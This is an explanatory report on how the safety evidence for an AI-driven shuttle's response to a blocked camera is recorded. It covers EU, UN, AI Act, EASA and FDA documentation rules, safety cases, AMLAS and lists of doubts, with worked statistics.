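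A planned international standard on AI safety in cars uses the same figure. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) cites Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, who gives the limit for automated driving as one failure in 10,000 operating hours. Developers are to divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each driving ten hours a day, would be allowed one failure a day, which is acceptable only if the fallback makes nearly all such failures harmless. The standard is also to include several levels of AI diagnosis and redundancy.

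The argument for requiring little evidence about the AI also assumes that stopping is safe. An aircraft's fallback has to keep the aircraft flying, so it can't be nearly as simple as a brake controller. A language model that answers medical questions can decline to answer, but no simple program can check whether the answers it gives are right. In these cases, either the AI itself has to be reliable or the fallback becomes so complex that it needs the same kind of evidence as the AI.

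A guard can also keep people safe while the system fails at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that guards mostly check for collisions and similar dangers, not whether the vehicle can complete its route. Failing to complete a route is mainly a nuisance for a shuttle but would be a safety problem for an ambulance. An operator whose shuttles keep stopping will also want to loosen the guard by raising the monitor's thresholds.

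The developer can reduce the evidence needed for the AI only where the guard's guarantee applies. With the LiDAR figures above, the guarantee at 20 km/h covers a standing pedestrian but not a patient who has fallen in the road outside the clinic, whose safety still depends on the trained detector.

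## How the evidence is recorded in design documentation

The shuttle's developer now has pedestrian counts, lens-covering trials, monitor statistics and a hazard analysis, which different teams produced at different times. An approval authority has to rely on the design documentation alone when it compares this evidence with what the shuttle does on a test track. So does an engineer who replaces a camera three years later and has to find out which results still hold.

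### The file for a driverless vehicle

The most exact rules on such documentation are in Annex III of the European Commission's 2022 regulation. The manufacturer prepares three sets of documents:

- A short information document becomes part of the approval itself.
- A formal package describes the design. The authority uses it as its basic reference and keeps it available for at least ten years after production ends.
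- Confidential material, such as the hazard analysis, stays with the manufacturer, but assessors can inspect it on site.

The manufacturer explains in the formal package how the vehicle stays safe when something fails. If the vehicle continues with reduced performance, the manufacturer must state the conditions that trigger this, define the "resulting limits of effectiveness" and explain whom the vehicle warns. If a backup takes over, the manufacturer must also explain how the change-over works and what checks it includes.

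The manufacturer must also list the parameters that the vehicle monitors and the warning for each failure condition. The clause on warnings refers to a point about remote operators and maintenance instead of the one about component failures, which looks like a numbering mistake.

For the blocked camera, the shuttle's entries could be:

| What the manufacturer states | Entry for the shuttle |
|---|---|
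| Condition for reduced performance | An opaque layer covers one lens |
| Limits of effectiveness | A top speed of 10 km/h, with at most 3% of pedestrians missed |
| Monitored parameters | Brightness and sharpness of each camera's images |
| Warning | A message to the control room and a sign for passengers |

The regulation's closest equivalent to an accuracy level for a faulty system is "limits of effectiveness". The example it gives is the immediate start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is a behaviour rather than a rate, so a developer could enter the 10 km/h and leave out the 3%. The 3% and the 95% would fit well under the information document's headings for acceptance criteria and the uncertainty of the results.

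The documentation requirements have no separate heading for the confidence threshold. The manufacturer must explain how every sensed variable affects the vehicle's behaviour, but the software calculates the pedestrian score from what it senses, so a developer who left the 0.05 threshold out of the documentation would not clearly break any rule.

If some of the evidence comes from simulation, the manufacturer adds a "simulation handbook" that states the limits of the models and the uncertainty in their results. Simulations that use random numbers must allow an exact rerun, so an assessor can reproduce a surprising result.

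The regulation sets some numerical requirements for vehicles without a fault. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian at first, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact, which for the shuttle means stopping. But the regulation sets no limit on the share of pedestrians that a vehicle may fail to detect, with or without a fault.

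### The authority's own fault tests

The authority also checks how the vehicle reacts to "a fault in any individual unit". Testers send the signals that a unit would produce if it failed internally. For the shuttle, they could replace the left camera's output with a plain brown image, then measure how soon the shuttle slows down and check whether it sends the warning. The results must correspond with the manufacturer's summary of its hazard analysis. The model test report has entries for the conditions, measuring devices, pass criteria, results and a comparison with the manufacturer's documents.

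A brown image tests only how the software reacts, so the developer still has to show that real mud produces a similar image. The model summary for the approval certificate also refers to a "single failure", but a puddle that splashes both lenses causes two. The authority must check some problems outside the vehicle, such as an absent remote operator, which is similar to what happened to Waymo in San Francisco.

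When assessors check a vehicle against its manufacturer's own documents, vague wording can make it easier to pass. Suppose the shuttle takes 0.7 seconds to start slowing. This contradicts "within 0.5 seconds" but not "promptly". The manufacturer has to define the limits, so an assessor can reject "promptly", but only if they notice the problem. The regulation requires assessors to know two car safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, but its clause on their competence doesn't mention machine learning.

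A handful of official tests also provides little evidence about a miss rate. A shuttle that misses 3% of pedestrians would detect ten dummies in a row 74% of the time, and one that misses 10% would do so 35% of the time. The authority can confirm on a test track that the shuttle slows down, but to check the 3% miss rate, it has to examine the developer's larger tests.

Official tests must also confirm that the vehicle "does not show unpredictable behaviour". The regulation doesn't define this phrase, but the sensible reading is that the vehicle should do what its manufacturer has specified, so a precise specification is again important.

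Once in service, the vehicle records every failure and every minimal risk manoeuvre, along with the software version running at the time, which lets investigators match an incident to the right documents. The required timestamps are accurate only to within a second, so the developer needs a finer log to show whether the shuttle started slowing within half a second.

The European Commission's 2026 amendment left these rules on documents and fault tests unchanged. It widened the manufacturer's duty to make safety arrangements with other companies, which now covers service providers involved in running the vehicles. These could well include the contractor that cleans the shuttle's lenses.

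### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but No. 185 is taking longer. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it remains a draft until the end of January 2027. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the forum establishes a GTR by vote, and each country then starts to bring it into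 national law or explains in writing why it can't. Neither text on its own yet requires the shuttle's developer to document anything.

Both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft GTR sets no single performance metric. The general standard is a "competent and careful human driver". The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected that this is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. The standard is even less helpful when a shuttle has a blocked lens, a fault with no obvious human equivalent.

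An amendment proposed shortly before the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns how manufacturers describe a system's response to failures. It lists the same four options as the European Commission's regulation: fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and removal of the automated function. It would also have manufacturers document the limits of each set of simulation tools.

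A guidance document is meant to explain how manufacturers can show they meet the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May draft that adds examples but no new obligations. The forum may adopt the final version in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Guidance cannot settle every problem. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. If a requirement has no matching assessment, a manufacturer could document it without anyone having a set way to check it. Another British paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), raises the possibility of new requirements for vehicles whose remote support fails to respond.

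Japan has asked the forum to consider vehicles in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan's paper mentions that such a model's behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident hard to trace. These vehicles are also hard to document, because a model that turns images directly into steering and braking may not produce a confidence score for pedestrians, which would leave no confidence threshold to record.

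### The AI Act

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk AI system must contain. The developer has to identify the system's version, explain the main design choices, describe the tests and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The developer must also state the expected accuracy, both overall and for the groups of people the system is meant for, and explain why the chosen metrics are suitable.

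Under Article 13 of the Act, the instructions for organisations that use the system must state the accuracy that the developer has tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. This partly fills the gap in Article 15, which doesn't explicitly link accuracy to faults. If a failed sensor makes a medical scanner less accurate, the developer has to mention this in the instructions. But Article 13 doesn't clearly require a figure for the loss of accuracy.

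Neither text mentions confidence thresholds by name. A threshold that decides whether a scanner reports a tumour is surely a main design choice, so Annex IV should cover it. The Act does not set a value for the threshold or the accuracy.

The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Its recitals list late standards and late preparations by national authorities among the reasons.

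The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety function. AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. The wording of a product's purpose can therefore help determine whether this documentation is required. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues note in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that the documentation is mandatory for AI in safety components when a notified body, an outside assessor, checks the product.

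### Aircraft and medical devices

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation. It is meant to fit the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As in EASA's earlier work with Daedalean, the applicant defines the operating conditions and the performance a model must reach in them, and keeps the evidence. The applicant chooses the accuracy figure and any confidence threshold.

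For large aeroplanes, existing aviation guidance links a "catastrophic" failure to a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a "hazardous" one to about one in ten million. These limits apply to functions of the aircraft, and the applicant has to work out what they imply for a neural network. The shuttle's developer had to choose the starting figure as well.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers thresholds more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The guidance recommends that manufacturers explain how they chose any thresholds, report performance with confidence intervals and give results for subgroups of patients. It also recommends that they cover faults in the risk assessment and known limitations in the labelling. The FDA sets no general accuracy figure, which makes sense because the devices vary as widely as heart monitors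 and tumour detectors.

The FDA also accepts plans for future changes, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. To write such a plan, it has to decide before it faces a deadline which changes require retesting.

| Rules | Faults | Accuracy levels | Confidence thresholds | Prescribed number |
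|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, with the limits of each degraded mode | Partly, through acceptance criteria | Not by name | None for accuracy |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Yes, as responses to failures | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | No single metric |
| AI Act, Annex IV and Article 13 | As risks and circumstances that affect accuracy | Yes | Only as a design choice | None |
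| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Through the safety assessment | Yes, chosen by the applicant | Left to the applicant | Failure rates from other aviation rules |
| FDA draft guidance | Through the risk assessment | Yes, with confidence intervals | Yes, with reasons | None |

None of these clearly requires a separate accuracy level, threshold and statistical confidence for each fault, so a developer who wants to show predictable behaviour under faults has to add them.

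### From records to a claim

*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes a safety case as claims about a system, the supporting evidence, and the reasoning that connects the two. Without that reasoning, a folder of test reports doesn't show why the shuttle is safe. Developers divide each claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each smaller claim directly.

For the blocked camera, the main claim is that the shuttle remains acceptably safe until someone cleans the lens. This could rest on four smaller claims: the monitor detects the blockage in time, the shuttle slows to 10 km/h, the detector then misses at most 3% of pedestrians, and staff clean the lens within three hours. The documentation must also give the reasons these four are enough. If staff stop cleaning lenses during the day, the other three claims may still be true, but they no longer support the main one.

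AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers a pattern for the part of this argument that concerns a trained model. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK's pedestrian detector. It has six stages, each with its own records:

1. Scoping sets out the model's role in the system and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. The developer turns those requirements into measurable ones for the model, such as a miss rate with one lens covered.
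3. The developer records where the data came from and why they suit the task. The model's developers don't get to see the data for the final verification.
4. A log of the training explains the design choices.
5. Verification results show whether the model meets each requirement on the withheld data.
6. For deployment, the developer explains how the rest of the system copes with wrong outputs, and keeps a log of the wrong outputs found in tests.

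AMLAS would cover the shuttle's detector but not its brakes or lens cleaning. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* provides similar patterns for a whole autonomous system.

### Writing down the doubts

People who build a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. A list of doubts, which engineers call defeaters, counteracts this. A doubt can concern the claim itself, the quality of the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim:

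| Doubt | Target | Answer so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the right lens covered, the shuttle may miss people who step off the right-hand pavement | The claim | It detected all 99 pedestrians in a separate test of that lens | Answered |
| The test cover may be easier to detect than real mud | The evidence | The monitor also reacted in time in 20 trials with mud from the loop | Partly answered |
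| All the test pedestrians knew that the shuttle was coming | The step from the evidence to the claim | None | Open |

The doubt about mud is correctly marked "partly answered". Twenty successful trials show, at 95% statistical confidence, only that the monitor fails on fewer than 14% of such blockages. The open doubt may be the most serious, because people who expect a shuttle probably don't step out from behind a parked van while looking at a phone. The developer could film ordinary pedestrians on the loop and stage the same movements with dummies.

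A doubt should stay on the list after it is answered, because the answer can stop being true. If the developer moves the right camera, the first doubt is open again. Someone from outside the team should also add to the list, because the team has already answered most of the doubts it thought of.

### A complete record for the blocked camera

With invented test results and version numbers, the whole record could look like this:

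| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | An opaque layer covers one whole lens within 0.1 seconds. The camera keeps sending images, and everything else works |
| Response | The shuttle slows to 10 km/h, alerts the control room and stays at or below that speed until staff have cleaned the lens |
| Time | It starts slowing within 0.5 seconds and reaches 10 km/h within 1.7 seconds. It is late in at most 1% of blockages |
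| Accuracy level | On the loop in daylight, at 10 km/h, it misses at most 3% of the people who enter its path within 15 metres, and makes at most one needless stop in 5 hours |
| Confidence threshold | It brakes when at least two of three successive images have a pedestrian score of 0.05 or more |
| Statistical confidence | 95%, for each limit and each lens separately |
| Test reference | LB-07 (left lens) and LB-08 (right lens). Each had 299 blockages with no late reaction, 99 pedestrians with no miss, and 15 hours with no needless stop |
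| Software version | Detector 4.2, threshold file 7, lens monitor 2.1, speed controller 3.0 |
| Known limits | No evidence for half-covered lenses, frozen images or two covered lenses. No miss rate applies while the shuttle is slowing. Only six of the 99 pedestrians in each test used wheelchairs |
| Duty of the operator | Staff clean the lens within three hours |
| Triggers for retesting | A new version of any listed software; a new or moved camera; more than 5% wheelchair users on the loop; blocked lenses for more than a tenth of driving hours; in one year, two pedestrians missed with a lens blocked, or eight blockages that the monitor didn't report |
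| Responsible person | Name, date and signature |

The threshold file has its own version number because an update can replace the model but keep the old threshold. With the version numbers of both the model and the threshold file in the record, a simple program can prevent the shuttle from starting if the two are incompatible.

In the line on statistical confidence, "separately" means that the confidence level applies to each limit on its own. The record contains six limits, three for each of two lenses. If each has 95% confidence, the developer can guarantee only 70% confidence that all six hold. To guarantee 95% for all six together, the developer would need about 99.2% for each, which would raise the number of pedestrians per lens from 99 to 158.

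Because there were only six wheelchair users, detecting all of them shows, at 95% confidence, only that the shuttle misses fewer than 39% of wheelchair users. Without that line, a reader could easily assume that the 3% applies to them too. The developer should close this gap in the evidence first because there is a clinic on the loop.

### Complete files and unsafe systems

Every entry in this record could be accurate, and the shuttle could still hit someone because mud covered half a lens. The record mentions this gap, but recording it doesn't prevent a collision. A developer under pressure may also focus on completing the form and choose a test that provides an entry instead of one the shuttle might fail.

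Consumer Reports argues that without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. The concern is strongest in the United States, where no authority approves a vehicle before sale. Consumer Reports welcomes the requirement to keep safety cases up to date as software changes, but it wants independent experts to check them.

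In the EU, the authority verifies the documents before approval, mainly through spot checks. Suppose a manufacturer lists 200 fault conditions, and in five of them the vehicle doesn't behave as described. If the authority tests 20 at random, it has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. It can do better by choosing the conditions that look most doubtful. But no sample from the list will include a fault that the manufacturer left out, so assessors also need to test faults of their own.

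The European Commission also requires a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management, valid for at most three years, and regular independent audits of its processes. These checks can reveal that a company skips retesting after updates, but are less likely to reveal that a test it always performs is poor.

Reports from vehicles on the road can reveal faults that nobody listed. Manufacturers must notify the EU authorities without delay when a collision injures someone seriously enough to need medical help. They have a month to report some other problems, such as a vehicle failing to reach a safe stop. Once a year they must use rates per hour or per kilometre to show that the vehicles perform as consistently as the pre-approval assessment suggested. Consumer Reports asks for similar data in the United States, including the miles driven and whether a system failure or remote assistance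 played a part, because crash counts alone don't show how risky a vehicle is.

For the blocked camera, though, pedestrian misses are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles has about 365 blockages a year, each lasting three hours. In those roughly 1,100 hours, about 11 people depend on the brakes. If the true miss rate were 9% instead of 3%, the fleet would have only about a one-in-four chance of reaching the trigger of two missed pedestrians within a year. A larger fleet would provide evidence faster, but the EU's small-series scheme, which covers driverless vehicles other than those with automated parking, allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

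Blockages that the monitor missed are a better warning sign. If the monitor misses 1% of blockages, cleaners will find about four unreported ones a year, and the chance of reaching the trigger of eight is about 3%. If it misses 3%, the chance is about 85%. The European Commission calls such measures leading indicators, in contrast to lagging ones such as crashes. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the Commission tested two leading indicators on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The AUROC for separating crashes from normal driving was 0.883 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision.

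Unlike those two measures, the count of unreported blockages would reveal a weak lens monitor, but only if the cleaners record every dirty lens before they wipe it.
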